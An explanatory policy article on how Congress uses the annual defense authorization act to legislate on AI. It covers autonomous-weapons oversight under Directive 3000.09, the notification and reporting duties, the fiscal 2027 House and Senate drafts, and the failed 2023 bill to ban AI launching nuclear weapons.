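# AI risk provisions in the annual US defense authorization act

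## What the annual defense bill is and why AI proposals are attached to it

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the law in which the US Congress sets defense policy each year. It determines how many ships and aircraft the military may buy, what soldiers earn and which weapons research goes ahead, and it includes many smaller instructions to the Pentagon. The fiscal 2026 version authorized $900.6 billion and was 3,086 pages long when released, according to The Fiscal Times' *Defense Spending Tops $900 Billion in Compromise 2026 NDAA* (2025).

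Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, counted nearly two dozen provisions on artificial intelligence in that act. Many push the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. Others require it to write standards for the models it uses, or to notify Congress when it waives its own rules on autonomous weapons. Lawmakers have also tried to use the bill to settle AI questions that have little to do with the military, such as whether states may regulate AI companies. They attach these proposals to the defense bill because it passes every year, while most separate AI bills fail to pass.

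### Authorization and appropriation

Congress handles defense money through two laws. In the NDAA, members authorize spending by deciding what the Pentagon may do and how much they think the work should cost. In an appropriations act, they provide the money. The bills' opening words reflect this difference. AIP's *National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for Fiscal Year 2026*, a bill tracker from the American Institute of Physics, gives the purpose of that year's NDAA as "to authorize appropriations". A November 2026 draft spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) opens with "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury" and then lists them, starting with $56.05 billion for Army personnel.

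The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the NDAA as a fairly reliable guide to what Congress will later fund, though the two can differ widely. When Congress finished the fiscal 2024 act in December 2023, the Pentagon was operating under a stopgap funding law. Harris (2023), in *Congress passed the FY24 defense policy bill*, reported that the department could not start most new initiatives, or go ahead with many purchases in the act, until a full spending bill passed. As a small exception, Congress authorized $100 million for the Air Force to begin a few programs early. Congress passed an NDAA for fiscal 2025 as usual, but the military spent that whole year on stopgap funding, for the first time in its history according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

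So an AI program that needs new money can become law and then go unfunded. A provision that orders a report or forbids a purchase is easier to carry out, since officials can usually comply with the staff they already have. But Congress can also assign work this way without providing resources for it. The fiscal 2026 act ordered the Pentagon to set up a senior committee on advanced AI, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee got no dedicated staff or budget.

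### "Must-pass"

A defense authorization act has become law for 65 fiscal years in a row, through fiscal 2026. Presidents vetoed the bill for fiscal 1979, 1989, 1996, 2008, 2016 and 2021, but an act still became law each time. Because of this record, people expect the bill to pass and call it "must-pass". No rule requires Congress to pass it, and the Pentagon's basic funding comes from other laws.

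Part of the pressure to pass the NDAA is practical, because many of the powers Congress grants in it lapse at the end of the fiscal year. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2025 National Defense Authorization Act* lists a one-year extension of expiring bonuses and special pay, alongside a 4.5 percent raise for the troops. Few members want to explain a vote against that. In *The National Defense Authorization Act*, Thornberry (2021) gives more of the credit to procedure, arguing that the bill keeps its support in both parties because so much of the work happens in public and so many ordinary members write part of it. Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee from 2015 to 2019, is not a neutral judge of its work, but the votes support his account for most of the period he describes. In five of the six years before he wrote,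 no more than two members of his committee opposed the bill.

Each act takes its name from the budget year it covers, and the federal budget year starts on October 1 of the year before. The fiscal 2026 act, then, covers October 2025 through September 2026. The three acts that matter most here all date from December:

- Fiscal 2024: final vote in Congress on December 14, 2023; Public Law 118-31.
- Fiscal 2025: President Biden signed it on December 23, 2024, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025) records; Public Law 118-159.
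- Fiscal 2026: President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025; Public Law 119-60.

The first part of a public-law number identifies the Congress that passed the law, and the second part is the law's place in the sequence of that Congress's public laws. Each Congress lasts two years. The 118th sat in 2023 and 2024, and the 119th covers 2025 and 2026.

### One year's calendar

The cycle is due to begin in early February, when the president sends Congress a budget request. Each chamber's armed services committee holds hearings and writes its draft in the spring, and the two chambers aim to agree on one text before October 1, but they rarely do. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) reports that the act has been an average of 45 days late since fiscal 1977. The fiscal 2026 act, whose budget request only reached Congress in May, was 78 days late.

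The drafting starts in subcommittees. Each armed services committee has seven, for subjects such as cyber policy, personnel and sea power, and each subcommittee's chair drafts its part of the bill. The chair of the full committee drafts the rest. Members then amend and approve the text in a session called a markup. The House markup is public and lasts twelve to twenty hours, by Thornberry's account, and members submit 300 to 400 amendments for it. The Senate committee holds nearly all of its markup in private. Practice varies from year to year. In 2025 the House subcommittees held no votes, and their drafts went straight to the full committee.

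On the House floor, the Rules Committee chooses which amendments members may offer, often hundreds of them, and the House considers many in batches. No Senate committee has this power, so the Senate relies on agreements that every senator must accept. If any senator objects, 60 of the 100 senators must vote to cut off debate, a step called cloture. Once both chambers have passed a version, negotiators merge the two. Traditionally, a conference committee of members from both chambers does this, but for fiscal 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026 the leaders of the two armed services committees settled the text among themselves. Each chamber then votes on the merged bill, and the president signs or vetoes it.

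For the fiscal 2026 act, the votes went as follows.

| Step | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Armed services committee approves its draft | July 2025, 55–2 | July 2025, 26–1 |
| Chamber passes its own version | September 10, 231–196 | October 9, 77–20 |
| Chamber passes the merged text | December 10, 312–112 | December 17, 77–20 |

The merged text won 81 more votes in the House than the House's own version had three months earlier, probably because a bill that also has to satisfy the Senate must drop some of what only one party wants. A provision that only one party supports has a poor chance of staying in the bill through December, even if it did well in September.

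The fiscal 2027 bill has put the "must-pass" label in some doubt. The committee votes were already less lopsided, at 44–12 in the House and 18–9 in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In June 2026 the House voted down the terms for debating the bill. In July it passed the bill 216–212, under terms that attached an unrelated measure on voter eligibility. A week earlier, a Senate vote to open debate had failed 50–46, ten short of the 60 required. Democrats blocked the bill because they objected to the Iran war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*.

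As of December 3 the bill had not become law. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune was trying to combine it with stopgap government funding and a farm bill. He thought the NDAA could pass "if we have a legislative vehicle for it to ride on". Normally the NDAA is the vehicle, and Congress attaches other measures to it. Thornberry warned in 2021 that the bill's long streak of annual passage attracts controversial measures that cannot pass alone, and that these could end the streak.

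### Why separate AI bills stall

Congress had dozens of AI bills before it as of September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a general framework from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan as joining the "growing ranks" of such frameworks.

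An AI bill introduced on its own is hard to pass. Its sponsor must first persuade a committee to take it up, and because AI touches commerce, the courts, science and national security, several committees may claim jurisdiction. The sponsor then has to win floor time from party leaders, who also have budgets and nominations to get through. In the Senate the bill will normally need 60 votes, which means support from both parties. The other chamber has to pass identical text. All of this must happen within one two-year Congress, because unfinished bills die when it ends.

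Members have responded by proposing more amendments to the NDAA, which still moves through Congress. Thornberry links this growth directly to the decline of other chances to legislate, now that party leaders and their staffs write most significant bills themselves. For the fiscal 2016 bill, House members filed 355 floor amendments and the Rules Committee allowed 135. For fiscal 2021, members filed 752 and the committee allowed 407. The House allowed 320 on the fiscal 2027 bill.

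The NDAA needs the same 60 votes in the Senate, but an AI clause inside it does not need 60 votes of its own. The fiscal 2024 act won 87 votes there, and probably few senators would oppose a whole defense bill over a paragraph on AI that they mildly disliked. Attaching a clause to the NDAA works best for minor provisions. If a clause is contentious enough to lose the bill votes, the negotiators have good reason to soften or remove it. Congress's attempt to override state AI laws through the fiscal 2026 act was dropped in this way shortly before the final votes.

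### Two precedents

Supporters of using the NDAA for AI policy can point to earlier defense bills that included measures much larger in scope than routine military administration, and Basumallik and colleagues cite two examples.

One is the Nunn–Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear and other weapons of the former Soviet Union. Its sponsors, senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, belonged to different parties. The program was first proposed as an amendment to the NDAA. It is a slightly loose precedent because a separate law created the program in 1991, but Congress expanded it through later NDAAs.

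The fiscal 2019 act is a clearer example. Congress used it to effectively bar the entire federal government, not just the Pentagon, from using equipment from certain Chinese telecommunications companies, including Huawei and ZTE. It is also a closer model for AI, because Congress placed a similar ban on certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in the fiscal 2026 act.

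Both measures were far-reaching, but they worked through the government's own actions. The government spent defense money abroad under one and stopped buying from particular suppliers under the other. Congress did not use either measure to tell American companies how to design a product or what to test before selling it to the public, which is what many proposals about AI risk would require.

### What fits in a defense bill

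The reason is partly that the armed services committees write the bill. Congress divides its work among committees by subject, and these committees have jurisdiction over defense. They can write provisions requiring the Pentagon to test its AI models, report on its autonomous weapons or change its contracts without another committee's consent. A requirement that private AI developers report dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department would normally fall under other committees' jurisdiction.

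To enforce this boundary, the House Armed Services Committee typically requires a letter before a member may offer an amendment that touches another committee's subject. In the letter, that committee's chair waives the right to review the amendment. The same requirement applies to the Armed Services chair's own draft of the bill. The waiver is meant to avoid delay, because without it the entire defense bill might have to go to the other committee next. An outside chair who dislikes a proposal, or would rather write a version of it in their own committee, can therefore keep it out of the markup by not signing.

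This bias is not absolute. A sponsor who fails in committee can try again on the House floor, where the Rules Committee may allow amendments that were blocked in committee on jurisdictional grounds. A companion *Defense Primer* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service notes that other committees often attach their own legislation to the NDAA, sometimes as whole extra divisions at the back, because the bill so consistently becomes law. But these additions have the approval of the committee concerned, so the arrangement helps little when that committee is deadlocked on a subject.

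The AI provisions in recent bills mostly concern defense and national security. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the fiscal 2025 act lists eight items on AI, all related to defense or national security work. They include a trial of AI software in depots and shipyards, a working group with allies, and a plan to make AI budgets reflect the cost of data. The summary omits what other committees attached, so it somewhat overstates the focus on defense. The drafts for fiscal 2027 have a similar focus, with provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement, adversaries' AI capabilities and the reporting of AI incidents inside the Pentagon.

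A sponsor who wants to influence private AI developers does best to write the proposal as a condition on what the Pentagon buys. Congress did this in the fiscal 2026 act when it ordered security standards for contractors that develop or host AI. Such a rule stays within the armed services committees' jurisdiction and gives the government some leverage over companies that want defense contracts, though developers that sell nothing to the Pentagon can ignore it.

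## The legal forms a provision can take, shown by the rules on autonomous weapons

A sponsor whose proposal fits the defense bill still has to decide how strong a provision to seek. For example, Congress could state an opinion that a person should remain responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, ask the Pentagon to report on the idea, order it to write a policy, or forbid weapons that violate the principle. Stronger forms attract more opposition, so sponsors often accept a weaker one to keep their proposal in the bill. On autonomous weapons, Congress has slowly moved toward stronger forms. It began by asking the Pentagon for briefings in the fiscal 2024 act, and a Senate committee has now drafted binding rules for fiscal 2027.

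### Nine forms, from weakest to strongest

| Form | Words that reveal it | Whom it binds | What follows if officials ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report language | "The committee directs", in a committee's report and not in the bill | Nobody, legally | An annoyed committee, which writes the next bill |
| Sense of Congress | "It is the sense of Congress that" | Nobody | Nothing |
| Statement of policy | "It is the policy of the United States that" | Usually no particular official | Criticism for departing from declared policy |
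| Study or report | "shall submit a report", with a date | The official named | Letters, hearings, sometimes a tougher clause next year |
| Notification duty | "shall notify", within some days of an event | The official or department named | The same; the action itself normally stands |
| Directive | "shall establish", "shall revise", with a deadline | The official named | A breach of law, which Congress mostly has to police itself |
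| Money withheld until a duty is met | "Limitation on availability of funds pending" | The office that needs the money | The money stays locked |
| Funding prohibition | "None of the funds may be used to" | Anyone spending the money covered | Unlawful spending, with possible penalties for the officials responsible |
| Flat prohibition | "may not", "Prohibition on" | Everyone the clause covers, whatever money they use | An unlawful act, even if it costs nothing |

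Report language is the easiest form to obtain because it never enters the bill. Each armed services committee publishes a report alongside its draft, and members use it for requests too small or too detailed for a statute. For fiscal 2027, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, used it to tell the Pentagon to survey its courses on electromagnetic warfare and recommend changes by the end of 2027. Both chambers' committees adopted the instruction, so it did not depend on the House–Senate negotiation, according to *Senate Moves FY 2027 NDAA Forward Amid Larger Uncertainty* (2026) from the Association of Old Crows, a professional body for electromagnetic warfare. The Pentagon usually follows such instructions because the same committee will decide on its requests the following year.

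A sense of Congress and a statement of policy both appear in the law, but neither normally requires anyone to act. Opponents lose little by letting one pass, and the sponsor gains a sentence to quote in later debates. A statement of policy is somewhat stronger because Congress uses it to declare the position of the United States, and an administration that departs from that position may have to explain why. Congress used a statement of policy when it first legislated on AI and the launch of nuclear weapons.

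Reports and notifications are harder to oppose than their legal force would suggest, because a member who votes against one is voting against giving Congress information. The usual objection is that they burden staff, which is a real problem when one act contains a great many of them. A report is due on a set schedule, so Congress may learn of a decision many months late, whereas a notification is triggered by an event, so the committees can learn of it while there is still time to react.

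With a directive, Congress starts to change what the Pentagon does, so the department has more reason to lobby against it. The directive's effect depends largely on what comes after "shall". An order to "establish a policy" lets officials write a weak one unless Congress also lists what the policy must contain. Directives are also hard to enforce in court. Judges seldom hear complaints that the Pentagon missed an internal deadline, because few people can show that the delay harmed them personally. Congress therefore relies on hearings, holding up nominations, or its control over funding.

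A clause that withholds an official's travel money gives that official a personal reason to comply. The contents list of *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027, includes several such clauses. One would limit the Air Force secretary's travel money until a briefing on a project at Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center. At least three others would restrict travel money for senior Pentagon officials. Committees do this when they think the department has stopped answering them, and *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. A travel limit is still a fairly easy threat for Congress to make, because it stops no weapons program and few members will defend an official's flights.

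A funding prohibition stops an activity by making it illegal to pay for. Officials who spend the money anyway can violate the Antideficiency Act, which carries disciplinary and criminal penalties for individuals. Congress often ties the prohibition to one year's funds and has to renew it to keep it in force. The Senate draft, for example, would extend a funding limit on research with certain academic institutions. A flat prohibition isn't tied to a budget. One in the same draft would bar "connected vehicles of concern" from military installations, no matter who paid for them.

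Prohibitions are politically the hardest provisions to pass, and sponsors often add exceptions to win support. The scale is therefore only a rough guide to how much a clause changes. A ban with a broad waiver may restrain officials less than a detailed directive. Whether a ban prohibits anything can depend on words such as "unless", "except" and "without", as it does in the Senate's draft rule on autonomous weapons.

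### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's existing rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it wrote itself and last reissued in 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, as well as less independent systems. The secretary of defense can change the directive without asking Congress.

Under the directive, designers must make these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that this means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require a person to control it by hand. The directive would allow a commander to study an area, decide that only enemy vehicles are likely to be there,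 and launch a weapon that then finds and destroys its targets by itself.

Most of its practical force comes from a review by senior officials, who must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice. The first approval comes before formal development begins, while the design is still easy to change. It requires the agreement of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second most senior officer. The second comes before anyone deploys the weapon in operations, when there should be a working system to judge. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, but the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

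In a case of "urgent military need", any of these officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive both approvals. Such requests are most likely during a war, when a badly tested weapon could also do the most harm. Outsiders cannot tell from the directive how many waivers the deputy secretary has granted. Congress has asked for more information in three defense acts in a row.

### Three duties to inform Congress

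The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The briefing must describe the change and the reasons for it. The committees would learn if the department loosened its own standard, but only after it had done so.

This did not show the committees how officials applied the directive when it was unchanged. A year later Congress required an annual report, due through December 31, 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys under the directive. The report must include any systems that received a waiver from the review. It gives the committees much of the missing information, but because it comes only once a year, they might not learn of a waiver until long after troops have used the weapon.

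Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act addresses the delay by requiring the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon or technology, give the reason for the waiver and estimate its duration. It must also be unclassified, although the department may attach a classified annex. Because the notice is unclassified, members can discuss it in an open hearing, even though it is not automatically public.

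If the deputy secretary waives the review for a new attack drone on March 1, the committees should hear of it by March 31. By then the drone may already be in combat, and section 1061 doesn't let them stop it. They can ask questions, hold a hearing or write a restriction into the next year's bill.

Basumallik and colleagues also note that the Pentagon must give the "anticipated" duration of a waiver but does not have to send a second notice if the waiver runs longer. A waiver that officials expected to last six months could continue for years without a new notice, and the annual report might not include waivers from earlier years. The researchers propose that Congress require a new notice for each extension and regular updates on any waiver that has no end date. This small change would keep section 1061 at the same level of the scale.

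All three provisions leave the Pentagon free to decide which weapons to approve, which probably made them easier to enact. Senators can vote to find out how many autonomous weapons there are whether they want more of them or fewer.

### The Anthropic dispute and the president's memorandum

In February 2026, a public dispute broke out between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, over who sets these limits. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Directive 3000.09 featured prominently in the dispute.

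Congress had passed little law on the question the two sides were arguing over. If the military may do whatever is lawful, the limits depend on what the law forbids, and on autonomous weapons Congress had so far used the defense acts only to request information. A contract is also a poor place for a general rule, because it covers only one company's models and the Pentagon can turn to another supplier.

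Several members of Congress responded with bills on autonomous weapons or military AI. Within a few weeks in spring 2026, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin made proposals, as did Kelly together with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced another bill on June 8. Theirs had the best route into the NDAA because Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defense spending bill. The Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10, with much of the Coons–Reed text in it.

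Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) attributes the proposed ban to the dispute in its headline. The draft supports this, because it covers both of the uses Anthropic had objected to. But Congress had already included a duty concerning autonomous weapons in each of the three defense acts it passed before the dispute. The dispute therefore better explains why senators suddenly turned to binding rules, and why they included domestic surveillance in the same draft, than why they took an interest in autonomous weapons at all.

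President Trump acted first, issuing National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5. It orders Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, or by September 3, and review it every year after that. One stated aim is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which could be read as a reply to a supplier that wanted to set its own limits. The memorandum also gives the department 120 days to revise its purchasing procedures to quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors, which would leave any single company with less power to bargain over terms.

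The order could trigger the oldest of the three duties. If Hegseth changes the directive, the Pentagon must brief the committees within 30 days, though the duty does not require him to wait for their reply.

### Two drafts for fiscal 2027

The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee both wrote provisions on autonomous weapons into their fiscal 2027 bills, at different strengths.

The House text is a directive in the legal sense, an order to an official to act. The Pentagon would have to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09, within one year of the bill becoming law. Because the president's deadline is 90 days, the House may be ordering a revision that the department will already have made. The provision would matter mainly for what it requires the policy to contain. The new policy would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility for the use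 of force" and include procedures for identifying which commanders or operators are responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an attack. The Pentagon would still write the rules, and could later rewrite them as long as they met those conditions.

The Senate committee would put the rules themselves into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee took the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment and added a requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, link that wording to Kelly, whose bill the committee also used in part.

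The directive has never clearly defined its human-judgment standard. The committee tries to give it content by listing what a system must have:

- a way for human operators to supervise it, with enough monitoring data to do so
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic it used to select targets

It must also comply with international law, the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy. Engineers can build to these requirements and testers can check them, at least in part. It is harder for a statute to settle whether an operator supervising forty drones can use the monitoring data in time.

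The committee would also write the directive's review process into law and specify how the Pentagon must test these weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office assesses weapons under realistic conditions, would have to establish that a system works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and is robust enough to keep failures to a minimum. The same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress approved both the new duty and the cut, the office could have too few people to apply the test criteria.

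Another part of the draft creates a repository for incidents, covering system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the House bill would set up a related program to identify, track, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The two differ in scope, but negotiators have less reason to remove a provision when both bills contain something similar. The repository may therefore be more likely to stay in the final bill than the design requirements, which have no close equivalent in the House bill.

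In its bluntest language, the Senate draft would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and ban the use of AI or autonomous technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association judges its surveillance protections less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals.

For conventional weapons, the draft forbids applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The clause is worded as a flat prohibition, but its effect depends on what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. If the standard keeps the meaning it has in the directive, a weapon that chooses its own targets remains legal as long as a person made a suitable decision to deploy it and the system meets the other requirements. Bloomberg Law's description of the clause as essentially a ban, and its headline about "killer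 robots", give too strong an impression. The committee did not want to stop such weapons. Elsewhere in the draft, it urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology and recommends a new command for robotic and autonomous systems.

Republicans who favor autonomous weapons could accept conditions on them more easily than a ban, which helps explain how a largely Democratic text got into a bill from a Republican-led committee. The majority accepted it into the draft's base text, so its sponsors did not have to win a separate vote on the Senate floor.

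### The case for and against putting the rules in law

The main argument for a statute is that the Pentagon can now rewrite or waive the limits on its own conduct. This can happen quickly, since NSPM-11 allows 90 days for a new directive and provides for a new review every year. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo said that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend). Officials following that memo have a reason to interpret "urgent military need" broadly. Under a statute, only Congress could change the basic standard, which would also bind the next administration and apply whichever company supplied the model.

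The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for robust guardrails in the fiscal 2027 act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations as it develops AI-enabled weapons. The center is a liberal think tank, but part of the case for guardrails does not depend on distrust of this administration, because a rule that any defense secretary can revise at any time gives allies, soldiers and suppliers little assurance.

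However, Basumallik and colleagues raise the risks of rigidity and obsolescence. Congress would be fixing technical requirements for systems that change much faster than it legislates. A requirement for manual control might suit a drone with a radio link but make little sense for one built to work where the enemy jams all communication. If the requirement proved mistaken, the Pentagon would have to wait for another act of Congress, perhaps during a war.

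The Senate draft does not directly address the directive's existing waiver process, so it is unclear whether the process would survive. A department policy cannot override a statute, so if Congress wrote the review into law without mentioning exceptions, the deputy secretary could lose the power to skip it in an emergency. Alternatively, Pentagon lawyers could argue that the power continued, leaving the question in dispute. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write all or part of the directive into law and expressly keep some ability to waive it. A waiver in the statute, combined with the notices under section 1061, would be clearer than a law that doesn't mention waivers, but it would also give the Pentagon back some of the discretion that supporters of the law want to limit.

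Their other suggestion is a sunset clause, which makes a provision expire on a set date unless Congress renews it. They propose an initial period of one to two years, so that Congress would soon have to review the rules and hear from the Pentagon about any trouble they had caused. A sunset clause fits the NDAA well because Congress writes one every year and is used to renewing provisions in it. The Senate's fiscal 2027 draft would extend a requirement and prohibition on C-130 transport aircraft, and would remove the expiry date from a counseling program for military families.

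A sunset also means that supporters must assemble a majority to keep the rule, whereas a permanent rule stays in force until opponents assemble a majority to repeal it. A hostile committee chair can end an expiring rule by leaving its renewal out of the bill. Timely renewal also depends on Congress finishing the NDAA on time, which it rarely does. With a one-year sunset, the human-judgment standard could lapse because of an unrelated Senate dispute. A two-year sunset, with expiry at the end of December instead of the start of the fiscal year, would reduce that risk but not remove it. Applying the sunset only to the technical requirements would be safer still, since the principle that a human must be responsible is unlikely to go out of date as the hardware changes.

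### Where the fiscal 2027 bill stands

None of this was law in early December 2026. The House passed its bill, H.R. 8800, on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The Congressional Research Service records that count for roll call 278, and MeriTalk's figure of 219–206 is wrong. Six Democrats voted for the bill and seven Republicans against it, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*. The House had rejected the first terms for debate in June, then approved a second set by only 214 to 211.

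Those terms created a further obstacle because they attached the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter identification requirements on voters. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that Trump had promised to sign no other legislation until that act reached him, and that Senate Republican leaders had said they lacked the votes to pass it.

The Senate committee's bill, S. 4784, stalled when a vote failed on July 14. Democrats objected to the growth in defense spending and to the Iran war, and neither objection concerned the AI provisions. The Republican majority leader, John Thune, also voted no, although he supports the bill. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*, attributes his vote to Senate rules that let a senator on the winning side ask for the vote again later, and reports that Thune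 immediately took the step that allows this.

The positions had moved little by autumn. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. On November 17, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged members to leave out provisions that he thought would harm the AI chip industry. In late November, Coons said Congress still had to agree on defense appropriations for the year (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). By December 3, Thune was looking for a larger package that could get the defense bill passed.

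The leaders of the armed services committees can negotiate a final bill even if the Senate never passes its own version. They did this for fiscal 2025, working from the House's bill and the Senate committee's draft. They could do so again and choose the House's order to revise a policy, the Senate's detailed rules, or something in between. They have until January 3, 2027, when the 119th Congress ends and both bills expire.

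## The ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, from failed bill to statement of policy

The Senate committee's proposed ban on AI deciding to launch a nuclear weapon revives an April 2023 proposal by four members of Congress to forbid the use of federal money for such a launch. In December 2024, Congress enacted a statement of policy that no official has to carry out. Most of the disagreement was over whether a law was necessary and how much it would rule out, since few people in Washington argued that a computer should be able to start a nuclear war.

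### The 2023 bill

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act with House Democrats Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and House Republican Ken Buck. The full text is in *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals. The bill's central clause would have barred spending federal money on using an autonomous weapons system to fire a nuclear weapon, or to choose or attack a nuclear weapon's targets, unless the system was under "meaningful human control". The ban applied to money for any fiscal year, so Congress would not have had to renew it.

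The sponsors took their definition of "autonomous weapons system" from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and specified the version that would be in effect when the bill became law. Otherwise the Pentagon could have narrowed the ban later by rewriting the definition.

The bill would have required "meaningful human control" of nuclear weapons, meaning human control over selecting and engaging targets and over when, where and how the weapons are used. This is stricter than the directive, which lets a commander release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

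The ban still had gaps. It covered the use of such a system but not its development, so the Pentagon could arguably have built and tested one. Officials would have had little reason, though, to pay for a weapon they could not use. The ban also did not cover software that only supplies information. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. If an AI made the same mistake and a president retaliated because of it, the bill would not have applied, since a human would have chosen the targets and ordered the launch.

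The sponsors presented the ban as writing existing policy into law. Their findings cite the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and a February 2023 State Department declaration that countries should keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. They also cite the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, which had recommended that the United States "clearly and publicly affirm" that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. A president can make such an affirmation without a statute, so the commission's advice supported the bill's aim more than it supported passing a law.

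The House version, H.R. 2894, dates from April 26, 2023, and went to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees, according to The Lobby News' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023). Neither chamber voted on the bill, though some press reports have since described it as passed. It expired with the 118th Congress in January 2025.

### The Lieu–Ciscomani amendment

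By the end of June 2023, without waiting for the committees, Lieu had drafted a floor amendment to the House's fiscal 2024 defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (Lieu, 2023) would have ordered the secretary of defense to make sure that nobody could launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control", whereas the April bill would have banned spending. The amendment does not mention AI or autonomous weapons. That made it broader in one way, because nobody would have had to show that a particular launch system met the directive's definition of autonomy. It kept the April bill's definition of meaningful human control, including control over targets.

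The amendment had support from both parties. Fox News reported in early July that its backers included Republicans Juan Ciscomani of Arizona and Zachary Nunn of Iowa. Its Democratic backers included Seth Moulton, a former Marine officer, and Rashida Tlaib, one of the most left-wing members of the House. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a related amendment that would have required the Pentagon to follow the State Department's declaration.

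On July 10 Lieu revised the text, deleting the definition and the explicit reference to targets. This left only the one-sentence order to the secretary, and the Pentagon would have decided for itself what counted as "meaningful". Lieu probably wanted the amendment to be among the uncontroversial ones that the House adopts in batches, and a short sentence in line with existing policy gave the committee's leaders less to object to.

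If so, the change did not work. Defense Daily reported that the Rules Committee had more than 1,500 amendments to review and that the House took up 290 of them on the first day of debate. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Amendments to H.R. 2670* lists that first group and has no entry for Lieu. The House debated more contentious amendments later that week. But in the bill it then passed, the table of contents published by the U.S. Congress shows no section on human control of launches under nuclear forces, where Lieu's text would have gone.

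The amendment therefore probably never reached the floor. Members did add an assessment of whether the United States can detect very small nuclear tests.

The House never sent Lieu's proposal to the House–Senate negotiators, so they did not reject it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary* (2023) covers the main nuclear provisions they settled that year, including those on missile silos, warhead retirements and a new sea-launched cruise missile. None of them concerns AI or human control of a launch.

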